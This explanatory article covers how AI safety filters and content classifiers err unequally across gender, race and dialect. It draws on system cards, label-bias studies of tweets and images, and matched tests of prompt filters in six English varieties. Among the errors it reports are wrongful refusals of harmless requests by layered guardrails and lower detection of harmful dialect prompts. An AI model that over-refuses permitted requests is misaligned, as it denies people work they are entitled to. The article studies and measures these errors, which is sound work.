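# Disparate impact of safety filters on depictions of particular groups

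## What safety filters do and how unequal errors are measured

A safety filter is any automatic step that blocks, removes, blurs or refuses material judged harmful, such as sexual or violent pictures, threats and abusive text. Companies filter the data they use to train AI models, the requests people make of those models, the models' outputs, and users' posts on social platforms. Filters that check a generative model's prompts or outputs while it is in use are also called guardrails. Most filters rely on a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score new material for harm. A classifier that scores for sexual content, and sometimes violence, is called an NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier.

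A safety filter's mistakes can fall unevenly on women and men, on people of different ethnicity, age or build, and on speakers of different dialects. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a convening at Columbia on open AI models, warned developers that safety classifiers often wrongly flag content related to marginalised groups. Lawyers and researchers call it disparate impact when a rule that names no group still burdens one group more than others. Disparate treatment is deliberately applying a different rule to a group, as a platform would if its policy let men show more skin than women. Disparate treatment can be found in a written rule, but disparate impact appears only in outcomes, so it has to be measured, and a careless measurement can find it where there is none.

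### Where a filter can act on one request

*Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes tests at Google Research that included the image-generation prompt "a female doctor sits in an office."

The first filter removes images from the generator's training data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety report for a September 2026 image generator, lists safety classifiers at this stage. The share of images removed depends heavily on which classifier the developer picks. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four safety classifiers over the same 7.94 million training images; the strictest flagged 12.76% of them and the most lenient 1.21%. A model trained only on images that the most lenient classifier had passed still produced unsafe pictures about 16% of the time on the test prompts, compared with about 20% for a model trained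 on the full set. Correcting a mistake at this stage takes a lot of computing because the developer must train the model again. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) estimates that retraining Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, takes more than 150,000 hours on high-end chips.

The prompt filter comes next. In OpenAI's system, a language model checks the request against company policy and refuses it if it fails, and a second model then checks all text and images that go into the generator. No new picture exists yet, so a mistake about the doctor could only come from the wording. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested several filters with the same requests in standard English and five dialects. It traced the unequal treatment to this handling of text and found that the image generator itself responded similarly to the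 dialects.

A developer can also steer the picture while the generator is making it. Diffusion generators start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image emerges. One method, Safe Latent Diffusion, pushes those steps away from harmful concepts, and another, PromptGuard, attaches a learned safety instruction to the request. Both return a picture instead of a refusal. The picture may differ from the one the user asked for, and the user may never learn why, which makes wrongful interventions hard to count. Kim and colleagues compared how well the steered and unsteered pictures matched the request and treated a large drop as a sign of over-censorship. They call this proxy coarse because a change of style or a loss of image quality can produce the same drop.

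The output filter then checks the finished image before the user can see it. *API Issue*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, describes a block at this stage. A request for six images returned only an error that gave the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". The prompt had passed, but the filter blocked something the generator happened to draw.

If the image of the doctor passes these filters and the user posts it, platform moderation may screen it again. According to OpenAI's system card for its video generator Sora 2, the company runs safety models on comments as well as prompts, video frames and audio transcripts. Social platforms apply similar classifiers to pictures from any source, including cameras.

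A harmless request has to get past every layer, and any one of them can stop it. Developers mostly report the other side of this, how much harm the layers catch together. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), testers used prompts designed to break the rules and counted 685 violating images. The image layer caught 598 of them and the prompt layer 529; together they caught 658 and missed 27. Wrongful refusals pile up across layers in the same way, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), on an earlier generator, has figures for both. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system avoided unsafe output in 95.5% of cases and complied with 94.1% of acceptable requests. Once the chat model could refuse as well, the first figure rose to 97.1% and the second fell to 85.6%. The extra layer removed about a third of the unsafe outputs and more than doubled the wrongful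 refusals. (The requests came from people hired to provoke the system, so ordinary users would presumably meet fewer refusals.)

The card for Images 2.5 reports that 1.09% of the adversarial prompts led to an unsafe image on screen, but it gives no rate of wrongful refusals and no breakdown by group. OpenAI counts more than 3 billion images a week, The Next Web reported in September 2026. At that volume, wrongly blocking even one image in a thousand would stop about three million a week.

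### How a score becomes a decision

A classifier gives content a score, and the filter acts when that score is above a threshold. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to the company's free moderation classifier, gives the example of a frame from a war film that scored 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier flagged the frame for violence but not for graphic violence. OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds, and according to a reply in the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, they are not simply 0.50.

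Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful material but also blocks more harmless material, and raising it does the reverse. Microsoft tells customers of its content filter to try different severity thresholds when they find either kind of mistake. Thresholds are not comparable across classifiers. Hao and colleagues set theirs to block the most explicit 5% of their generated images, which put it at about 0.09, far below the customary 0.5 or 0.9. They attribute this to the training data, from which they had already removed explicit images. One of the prompt filters in the dialect test uses its own scale and acts on scores above 9.0131. Scores can also change over time. OpenAI warns developers that custom rules based on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

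A score may not mean the same thing for every group. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) says the classifier may be biased with respect to demographic attributes because its training data probably is. The document reports the classifier's accuracy on text for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content (1 would be perfect), but gives no error rate for any group of people.

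### Counting the two kinds of mistake

A wrongful flag, or false positive, is harmless material that the filter flags. A missed harm, or false negative, is harmful material that it lets through. Wrongful flags can erase a group from generated imagery, and on platforms they reduce people's income and reach. Missed harms leave people exposed to abuse, and a filter that misses more of the abuse aimed at one group protects that group less. Outsiders often can't check for these errors. For example, buyers of classifiers for child sexual abuse images typically cannot find out the false negative rate, or how gender and skin tone affect it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*.

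Counting either kind of mistake requires a reference judgment of what is harmful, usually made by people. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two annotators labelled 400 generated images separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker matched their labels on 59.0% of the images, and the best of the three classifiers tested matched them on 89.2%. A single agreement figure doesn't show how many mistakes were of each kind, so auditors use a separate rate for each.

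The rates all come from four counts. TP (true positives) is the number of harmful items flagged, FP (false positives) is the number of harmless items flagged, FN (false negatives) is the number of harmful items let through, and TN (true negatives) is the number of harmless items let through. In a hypothetical example, a filter checks 10,000 pictures of group A and 10,000 of group B, and 200 in each set are harmful. The filter catches 180 (90%) of the harmful pictures in each set and misses 20. It wrongly flags 1% of the harmless pictures of group A and 4% of those of group B.

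| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all | 200 / 10,000 = 2% | 200 / 10,000 = 2% |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 20 / 200 = 10% | 20 / 200 = 10% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 98 / 9,800 = 1% | 392 / 9,800 = 4% |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / all | 278 / 10,000 = 2.8% | 572 / 10,000 = 5.7% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 180 / 278 = 65% | 180 / 572 = 31% |
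| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 9,882 / 10,000 = 98.8% | 9,588 / 10,000 = 95.9% |

The gap of three percentage points in the false positive rate means 98 wrongful flags for group A and 392 for group B. Precision, the share of flagged pictures that are harmful, is half as high for group B. Most flagged pictures from group A are harmful, while about two in three from group B are harmless. Accuracy barely reflects this difference, because harmless pictures vastly outnumber harmful ones and the filter gets most of them right. A filter that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate on these pictures, which is higher than the real filter's accuracy on group B.

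A filter with one threshold can still wrongly flag pictures of group B more often, probably because harmless pictures of that group score somewhat higher on average, so more of them land above the threshold. A similar problem has been measured in medical imaging. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 models that read chest X-rays for signs of disease. The false positive rate differed significantly between race groups in all of them. The models' ability to rank X-rays with a finding above those without one, which doesn't depend on a threshold, differed significantly in only 40, so a test of ranking ability alone would have passed many of them as fair. In the median model, the race group with the highest false positive rate had 21 more false positives per 100 healthy X-rays than the group with the lowest. One model wrongly flagged a collapsed lung in 34 of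 100 X-rays of Asian patients who didn't have one, compared with 11 of 100 for Hispanic patients.

### A skewed filter or skewed material

The easiest figure to collect is the flag rate, since nobody has to decide which flags were right. It is also the easiest to misread. The flag rate combines three other quantities:

flag rate = base rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

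A third group, C, also has 10,000 pictures in this example, of which 600 are harmful. The filter treats it exactly as it treats group A, catching 90% of harmful pictures and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. It flags 540 harmful and 94 harmless pictures, a flag rate of 6.3%. That is higher than group B's rate, yet group C has the fewest wrongful flags of the three. A filter can also flag groups at equal rates while treating them unequally. If only 100 of a group's pictures were harmful and the filter flagged 2.8% of the group's pictures, as it does for group A, close to 2% of the harmless ones would have to be wrongly flagged, almost double group A's share. Precision also varies with the base rate (group C's precision is 85%). Where base rates differ, a filter that makes both kinds of mistake cannot have equal precision and equal error rates for all groups at once.

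In generated images, the base rate depends partly on the generator. For *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) made 26,400 pictures with two versions of Stable Diffusion from prompts such as "Front photo of a happy Black woman", changing only the adjective, the race and the sex. Both versions showed women with more exposed skin at the neck, shoulders and chest than men, whatever the adjective. A filter for sexual content could therefore flag more pictures of women even if it judged every picture correctly. An NSFW classifier did flag the pictures of women more often, which Doh and colleagues take as support for what they saw by eye. That result is weak evidence on its own, because a classifier that over-flags women would also produce it.

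The figures from Google Research have the same ambiguity. When Hao and colleagues left the person's sex out of the prompt, their 5% filter would have blocked 4.8% of the pictures showing feminine-presenting people and 3.1% of those showing masculine-presenting people. They present this as a seemingly neutral filter with unequal effects, which is disparate impact in the plain sense. The difference could come from the classifier scoring equivalent pictures differently or from the generator drawing the women more explicitly, and these rates don't separate the two causes. With matched prompts, such as those for a female and a male doctor, the gap reversed, and the filter would have blocked 1.2% of the feminine pictures and 2.4% of the masculine ones. Hao and colleagues call this parity within a one-point margin, which is generous when the gap is 1.2 points and one rate is twice the other. Matched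 prompts can also still produce pictures that differ in explicitness. Nobody labelled the blocked images, so all of these are flag rates rather than false positive rates.

A harmless request may return no picture because the classifier wrongly blocked a harmless one or because the generator made a sexual one. The difference matters little to the user, but the fix depends on it. Retraining the classifier won't help if the generator keeps producing pictures of undressed women, and improving the generator won't help a photographer whose real pictures go through the same classifier after posting. To tell the two causes apart, a tester needs either human labels on the pictures, to compare error rates among harmless ones, or the same material with only the group feature changed.

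The second approach is simplest with text, where it can greatly reduce the measured gap between groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested language models as hate speech classifiers on HateCheck, a published set of test sentences. One model wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On sentences worded identically for all seven groups, its excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points (margin of error 0.2 to 7.8). Much of the raw gap arose because 8 of the 13 wrongful flags fell on slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed for use among themselves, and HateCheck has sentences of that kind for only some groups. Those eight flags were still wrong, and a filter that makes them will silence people who use such words among friends. But a developer who relied on the raw comparison would have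 blamed the mere mention of Black people, and correcting for that would have left most of the mistakes in place.

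## Studies of labels and definitions: how the skew gets in

For most of the field's history, people supplied the labels that classifiers learned from. Training adjusts the model until its scores match those labels as closely as possible, using any feature that helps. If a word, a dialect or a kind of body appears more often in the examples labelled harmful, that feature starts to raise the score, even for harmless material. This can happen without the developer mentioning any group or the annotators making any mistakes.

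### Identity words as false signals

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, examined a toxicity classifier built at Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company. They had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and early versions gave high toxicity scores to statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. If the training set had the same share of toxic comments as the team's test set, about 9.6%, a comment containing "gay" had a roughly 58% chance of being toxic.

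| Word | Share of toxic comments with it | Share of all comments with it | Implied chance that a comment with it is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

In a model that adds up evidence word by word, "gay" would multiply the odds of toxicity by about 13. Jigsaw's model could use context to some extent, but its training data had too few harmless comments containing the word for it to learn when context mattered.

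Dixon and colleagues then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all of them harmless, that contained the affected words. For comparison, they trained another model with 4,620 random passages. They tested both on 77,000 sentences built from templates such as "I am a [identity]" and "I hate all [identity]". The score for ranking toxic sentences above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.952 to 0.960 with the targeted passages and fell to 0.946 with the random ones. The gain was small, but the two models differed only in the added passages, so the mix of examples must have caused at least part of the problem.

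Correct labels therefore don't protect a filter from this kind of skew. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) argues the same about dialect, saying that a model can learn and amplify a false link between a dialect and abuse even if the labels are perfect.

### Dialect in the labels of tweets

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled for abuse. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model built from 60 million tweets and US census data on where those tweets came from. In the smaller collection, the correlation between AAE and the label "offensive" was 0.42 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).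 In the larger one, the correlation between AAE and "abusive" was 0.36.

The team then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly classified 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of non-offensive tweets in white-aligned English, the kind typical of mostly white neighbourhoods. Its overall accuracy was nevertheless higher on AAE tweets (94.3% against 87.5%), which is possible only if at most about one in eight AAE tweets in the collection was labelled non-offensive. The classifier trained on the larger collection also made the opposite error, passing as normal 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of such AAE tweets.

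On tweets from outside the two collections, the classifiers were more than twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive or abusive. Tweets by people who had identified themselves as African American in a survey were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled offensive as tweets by white participants. Both comparisons measure how often tweets were flagged, so reading them as bias requires assuming, as Sap and colleagues explicitly do, that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other.

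A correlation in the labels doesn't prove that the annotators misjudged anything. The builders of the smaller collection had searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech vocabulary, so its AAE tweets were included because they contained listed words. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on the annotators, in which separate groups of workers rated 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each group. One group saw only the text. Another also saw the estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race, and a third was prompted to think about the author's likely race.

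Workers who saw only the text said that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. That share fell to 33.1% with the dialect shown and 30.1% with the race prompt. The share of ratings in which workers said a tweet offended them personally fell from 26.9% to 18.0% with the race prompt. The drop with dialect alone was smaller and not statistically significant.

The tweets had the same wording in all three groups, so part of the offensive labelling came from missing context, though it is hard to say how much. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also has no independent standard for which rating was right.

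Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested whether the pattern was limited to a couple of datasets. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five datasets, then ran all five on tweets by users who mostly wrote in black-aligned or white-aligned language. The classifiers had eleven negative categories in total, such as hate speech, harassment and sexism, and they assigned black-aligned tweets to nine of these significantly more often than white-aligned tweets. The gap was widest for the classifier trained on a dataset that Davidson had helped to build, the smaller of the two that Sap and colleagues used. It labelled 17.3% of black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned tweets offensive.

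Vocabulary could explain much of this. One variant of the n-word, common and usually harmless among Black speakers, was fifteen times as frequent in the black-aligned tweets. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing it, most gaps narrowed and some reversed. The classifier trained on Davidson's own collection labelled 57.8% of these black-aligned tweets hate speech, against 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets with a common sexist insult, a classifier trained on another collection labelled black-aligned tweets hate speech 2.7 times as often, a wider gap than in the full set of tweets. The test tweets had no hate speech labels of their own, so these too are flag rates, and Davidson and colleagues say they cannot rule out real differences between the two sets of tweets.

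The skew may begin when researchers collect tweets by keyword, which takes in more from communities that use those keywords casually. Annotators then judge the tweets without context, and using expert annotators didn't clearly help. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the five collections, but a classifier trained on it still called black-aligned tweets sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones (2.3% against 1.2%).

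Studies like these show one way skew can enter a filter, but only tests of the finished filter can show how it behaves. Both teams trained their own classifiers on public tweets. A company may have used other labels, added harmless examples as Jigsaw did, or chosen a threshold that narrows or widens the gap. The 2019 classifiers were also far simpler than the language models that now screen prompts and posts.

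In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) still rely on the studies by Sap, Davidson and Dixon to explain how dialect and identity become signals of harm. They also point out that, on the HateCheck test sentences, four earlier models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but were right only about 18% to 40% of the time on harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. They attribute this gap to training data that contains plenty of friendly swearing and very little friendly use of slurs.

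They also argue that wrongful flags and missed harms both happen because systems judge a message by its vocabulary rather than by what it does. On this view, a system lets a politely worded threat through and flags a joke between friends because of the words used. This is plausible, but much of the evidence for wrongful flags comes from English dialects, while much of the evidence for missed harms comes from languages with little training data.

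### Who does the labelling

Missing context may explain part of the skew, and prejudice among annotators might explain some of the rest. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questionnaires about their beliefs, including a standard scale of racist attitudes. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post.

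The abstract reports that people who scored high on the racism scale were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate AAE posts as toxic. The second link is much weaker than the first. The correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of racism was −0.57 for anti-Black posts, which accounts for about a third of the variation between raters, and 0.089 for AAE posts, which accounts for less than 1%. In the first study, racist beliefs were not significantly linked to how offensive people found the AAE posts, and Black and white annotators did not differ on that either. In the second study, however, conservative raters judged AAE posts somewhat more offensive and more racist.

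Annotators' prejudice therefore seems to contribute more to missed harms than to wrongful flags. A filter trained on prejudiced annotators' labels will let through more abuse of Black people, but their attitudes explain little of the excess flagging of AAE. This fits the earlier experiment, in which telling people about the dialect shifted the ratings. The null result for race also makes it doubtful that hiring more Black annotators would by itself fix the labels, although that conclusion rests on only five AAE posts.

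Sap and colleagues also compared people's ratings with scores from Perspective API, Jigsaw's widely used toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, the correlation between its scores and people's racism ratings was 0.29 for people who scored high on the racism scale and 0.17 for people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they call this part a pilot.

More recent work has studied generated images instead of tweets. To build the DIVE dataset, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025, *Whose View of Safety?*) recruited raters in the United States and Britain from 30 equally sized groups, one for each combination of two sexes, three age bands and five ethnic categories. After quality checks, 637 people remained. They judged 1,000 generated images, each shown with its prompt, on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", once for themselves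 and once for other people. Raters from 20 to 30 of the groups judged each image.

Women tended to give higher scores than men. With age, ethnicity and topic held constant, a randomly chosen woman's rating was higher than a randomly chosen man's with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters and 0.503 for the youngest group compared with the oldest. When people estimated the harm to others, the three probabilities fell to 0.52, 0.53 and 0.502, so some of the disagreement is about personal reaction and not about what is acceptable to show.

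These differences are modest, and people within a group disagreed nearly as much as people across groups. Agreement was only 0.24 among all raters and 0.25 among women, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The groups that stood out were narrower, such as Black raters aged 18 to 27, who agreed with one another 1.38 times as much as they agreed with everyone else.

Small differences can still change labels, because a typical safety evaluation averages only three to five ratings per image. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category (stereotypes and hate), pools of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the remaining raters would have passed. A pool of white raters missed 17 that the others flagged. In each category, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men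 passed. So a developer who drew annotators mostly from white men would label some biased and sexual images as safe, and a filter trained on those labels would learn to pass them.

Rastogi and colleagues also ran two open safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, on the same images. LlavaGuard labeled 34% of them unsafe and ShieldGemma 2 labeled 25%, close to the 24% that a majority of professional raters trained in safety policy marked unsafe. Only 88 images were labeled unsafe by all three. Judged against the diverse pool's most common rating, both classifiers and the policy raters missed a large share of the bias images, though LlavaGuard and the policy raters did better on sexual and violent ones.

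The paper charts how closely each classifier's scores tracked each group's ratings, but the text gives no figures for them. It gives figures for a version of Google's Gemma, a small general-purpose model that the team used as a stand-in rater. When Gemma was not told to take any group's view, its scores were almost unrelated to any group's ratings. The rank correlation was 0.009 with Black raters, 0.029 with white raters and 0.033 with East Asian raters. Telling it which group's view to take raised the average to about 0.23, with little difference between groups (0.217 for Black raters, 0.235 for white raters).

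DIVE probably overstates how much people disagree about ordinary pictures, because the team chose images that earlier raters had disagreed about. It compares raters and doesn't compare error rates on images of women with those on images of men, so it bears on depictions indirectly, through whose judgment becomes the label.

### Skin colour and web captions

Early nudity detectors searched for patches of skin-coloured pixels rather than learning from labels on whole pictures, so their definition of skin colour determined which people's bodies they could detect. In *Color Invariant Skin Segmentation*, Xu, Sarkar and Abbott (2022) tested three older colour-based methods of finding skin on 2,000 photographs, grouped by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I for the lightest skin to VI for the darkest. They scored each method out of 100 for finding all the skin and marking nothing else. The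 methods scored between 68 and 76 on types II to V, but only 47, 56 and 47 on type VI.

Most people in the photographs Xu and colleagues used for training were light-skinned, so neural networks trained on them had a similar but smaller weakness. Two networks scored about 90 to 92 on the middle skin types and 83 and 85 on the darkest, type VI. Training on recoloured copies of the photographs raised one network's type VI score from 84.7 to 86.1 and lowered the other's from 83.4 to 83.0.

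The study tested skin detection, not nudity filters, and its score doesn't separate missed skin from background mistaken for skin. If a detector misses dark skin more often, a filter built on it would miss more nudity of dark-skinned people but also wrongly flag fewer of their harmless pictures. This may be the opposite of the skew people usually expect.

Later image classifiers often start from a model trained to match web images with the text around them, such as OpenAI's CLIP, the best known. Three of the nine classifiers that *SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses for comparison build on CLIP, including the NSFW detector from LAION, a group that publishes open image datasets. The filter can therefore inherit any link in the web text between a group and pornography before anyone has labelled an image to train it.

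Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, looked for links between words for groups of people and sexual content in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 414 million captioned images built partly as an open substitute for CLIP's undisclosed training data. Searches for "Latina", "Indian", "Nigerian" or even "aunty" returned images from pornographic sites. To check that the search tool was not to blame, they counted words in the captions themselves. A sexual term appeared in the caption or web address for 28.2% of the 37,769 captions containing "Latina", 34.1% of the 34,516 containing "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin) and 16.4% of the 16,766 containing "nun".

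The percentages are rough. The list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", which have many innocent uses, and if the check matched parts of words, "hot" would also have caught every address containing "photo". Birhane and colleagues report no rate for a neutral word such as "woman" or "European", so the counts don't show how much more often "Latina" entries were flagged than entries for an ordinary term. LAION's own automatic tag marked only 918 of the roughly 10,700 suspect "Latina" entries as NSFW, which could mean that the tag missed a lot of pornography or that the word list caught a lot of harmless material. The search results are firmer evidence because people looked at the pictures. The study did not train a filter on the captions to measure its effect on harmless photographs of Latina women.

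### Definitions that treat women differently

Labels can be skewed even when every annotator follows the instructions, if the instructions themselves are skewed. SafeVision is an image guardrail that takes its policy as text, so Xu, Pan and colleagues publish the category definitions they gave it. Their manually labelled test set of 2,863 images has a "Woman Breast" category for images of bare female breasts, but no counterpart for men's chests. Another category, "Sexy", covers suggestive pictures without exposed genitals. One of its rules begins "In the case of women" and applies to a naked woman who covers herself with her hands. Other entries cover breasts visible from the side or below, and pictures that emphasise the breast without showing the face.

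The same text is even-handed elsewhere. Close-ups of the groin and buttocks count "regardless of male or female", and the same standard applies to same-sex and opposite-sex couples. The "Normal" category exempts sumo wrestlers, who compete nearly naked and at the professional level are all men. It also exempts art showing an exposed person of either sex.

This is disparate treatment, and many platforms would defend it as a reflection of law or of what their users expect. Auditors can easily overlook its effect on measurement. If a filter applies these definitions perfectly to beach photographs of a topless woman and a topless man, it flags only the woman, and an auditor who uses the definitions as the reference counts no error. The false positive rates for women and men could be identical. An auditor can find this skew by reading the policy or by using labels from people who worked under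 a different policy.

Written policies are at least easy to change. SafeVision takes its categories from the prompt, so a developer could rewrite the rule about women without retraining the model, although its training examples would still reflect the older definitions. Those examples came from LAION-400M, and other models did much of the labelling. After an initial automatic filter, Xu, Pan and colleagues kept an image in a harmful category only if four vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, all agreed that it met the definition. This requirement removes the random mistakes of any one model, but it would not remove a mistake that all four shared, such as having learned from the web to classify certain bodies as sexual.

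## Matched tests of text filters: dialect and identity words

The label studies compared real tweets, and the tweets in each dialect came from different people writing about different things. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) has the same problem in its test of toxic-bert, an open toxicity classifier. The classifier's average toxicity score was 0.28 for 10,000 tweets in AAE and 0.15 for 10,000 in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that most filters were trained on and that dialect tests use as their baseline. Its average obscenity score was also more than twice as high for the AAE tweets, so swearing may explain part of the gap. Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless without anyone reading them to check, and acknowledges that some may not be.

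A matched pair avoids this problem because its two test items differ only in the group feature, so if the filter treats them differently, that feature must be the reason. In one pair from Ghimire, a sentence about a man pointing a gun at a woman scored 0.68 when the man was Christian and 0.90 when he was Muslim. With a threshold of 0.70, the filter would flag only the sentence about the Muslim man.

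A single matched pair can show that a filter treats two versions of a sentence differently, and auditors use hundreds or thousands of pairs to measure how often this happens. They calculate the filter's error rate on each group's version of the sentences and subtract its error rate on the baseline version. Because the versions are the same apart from the dialect or identity words, differences in topic, tone and base rate cancel out.

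A matched test only works if both versions mean the same thing and are equally harmful. Swapping one identity word for another usually meets that condition, but not always. For example, telling women to get back in the kitchen is an old insult, while telling men to do so is just odd. Dialect is harder to match because a rewrite can change grammar, vocabulary and tone at once.

### The same image requests in six kinds of English

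In August 2026, Kim and colleagues used matched pairs to test filters that screen prompts for image generators. Their set had 4,616 prompts in SAE. Of these, 2,400 were harmless descriptions of animals, food, homes, people, landscapes and vehicles, based on captions from a public photograph collection. The other 2,216 were harmful prompts from a published test set, in categories such as gore, pornography, weapons and drugs. A language model, GPT-5.4, rewrote every prompt in AAE, Chicano English (common in Mexican American communities), Colloquial Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English, producing 23,080 dialect versions. The team excluded any prompt that the model refused to rewrite in any of the five dialects, so all six varieties cover the same prompts.

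NSFW-T, an open text classifier that scores prompts from 0 to 1 and flags those above 0.5, had the highest rates of wrongful flags. Of the 2,400 harmless prompts, it flagged 374 (15.6%) in SAE, 777 (32.4%) in AAE and 1,050 (43.8%) in Chicano English. Compared with SAE, the rate did not rise for Indian English and fell by almost half for Jamaican English. The last column of the table comes from a control test that used typos instead of dialect.

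| Variety | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Change from SAE (percentage points) | Change with typos instead of dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | – | – |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | +28.2 | −0.1 |
| African American English | 32.4% | +16.8 | 0.0 |
| Colloquial Singaporean English | 21.3% | +5.7 | +0.4 |
| Indian English | 15.7% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | −7.5 | −0.1 |

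A request for a photograph of a boy doing a skateboard jump scored 0.05 in Standard American English and 0.92 in African American English. A request for a passenger train at a station at dusk scored 0.15 in Standard American English and 0.93 in Chicano English.

NSFW-T also caught more of the harmful prompts in AAE (88.1%) than in SAE (71.6%). In both varieties, the share of harmful prompts it caught exceeded the share of harmless prompts it flagged by about 56 percentage points. The filter seems to score both harmful and harmless prompts higher in AAE without getting worse at telling them apart. It did get worse in Chicano English, where it caught only a few more harmful prompts than in SAE and the gap shrank to 32 points. In Jamaican English, the gap grew to 65 points.

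NSFW-T is a poor filter even in SAE, where it blocks almost one in six requests for pictures of things like food and landscapes. Customers would soon complain if a commercial product did this, so these rates are weak evidence of how commercial filters behave.

The other open filter, LatentGuard, compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts. Its behaviour changed most on the harmful prompts, of which it caught 37.3% in SAE and 52.4% in AAE. Kim and colleagues count this increase as over-flagging, but these flags were correct, so it is hard to see them as a burden on people who write in AAE. Its rate of wrongful flags also rose, from 3.8% in SAE to 8.1% in AAE and 8.6% in Singaporean English.

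OpenAI's moderation service had the opposite problem. It caught 30.0% of the harmful prompts in SAE but between 25.4% and 29.8% in the five dialects, and it flagged no more than 0.25% of the harmless prompts in any variety. The SAE rate is low partly because more than a third of the prompts labelled harmful asked for logos, cartoon characters, political figures or political metaphors, while the service looks for things like violence, hate and sexual content. That can't explain the lower rates in dialect, because every variety has the same prompts. The service also caught fewer harmful prompts in two regional varieties of German and Arabic, by 7.7 and 2.5 percentage points.

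A miss of this kind harms the people who see the picture or appear in it, not the person who asked for it. Kim and colleagues describe the result as less protection for dialect speakers. That would follow if people who write in a dialect mostly aim their abuse at others who share it, which is plausible on a social platform, but the audit didn't test this.

### Dialect or unfamiliar text

A filter that learned mostly from SAE might react to any text that looks unusual. To check this, Kim and colleagues replaced, deleted and swapped random letters in the SAE prompts until each misspelled prompt was as far from the original (measured by CLIP's text encoder) as the dialect version was. They did this five times, averaged the results, and subtracted the effect of the typos from the effect of the dialect.

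Typos barely changed how often NSFW-T wrongly flagged prompts, so they explain almost none of the rise in AAE and Chicano English. The skateboard request scored 0.04 with typos. The Indian English results support this, since its harmless prompts differed from the originals about as much as the Singaporean ones did, and NSFW-T flagged no more of them than of the originals. A similar classifier that the team trained only on SAE also over-flagged harmless dialect prompts, which suggests that the training data cause the problem.

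In the control, typos raised LatentGuard's wrongful flags by between 2.5 and 5.2 points. Subtracting that effect left only 1.2 points of the rise in AAE and 1.4 in Singaporean English, so most of LatentGuard's extra wrongful flags in dialect look like a reaction to unfamiliar text. Dialect itself lowered detection by OpenAI's service by at most two percentage points.

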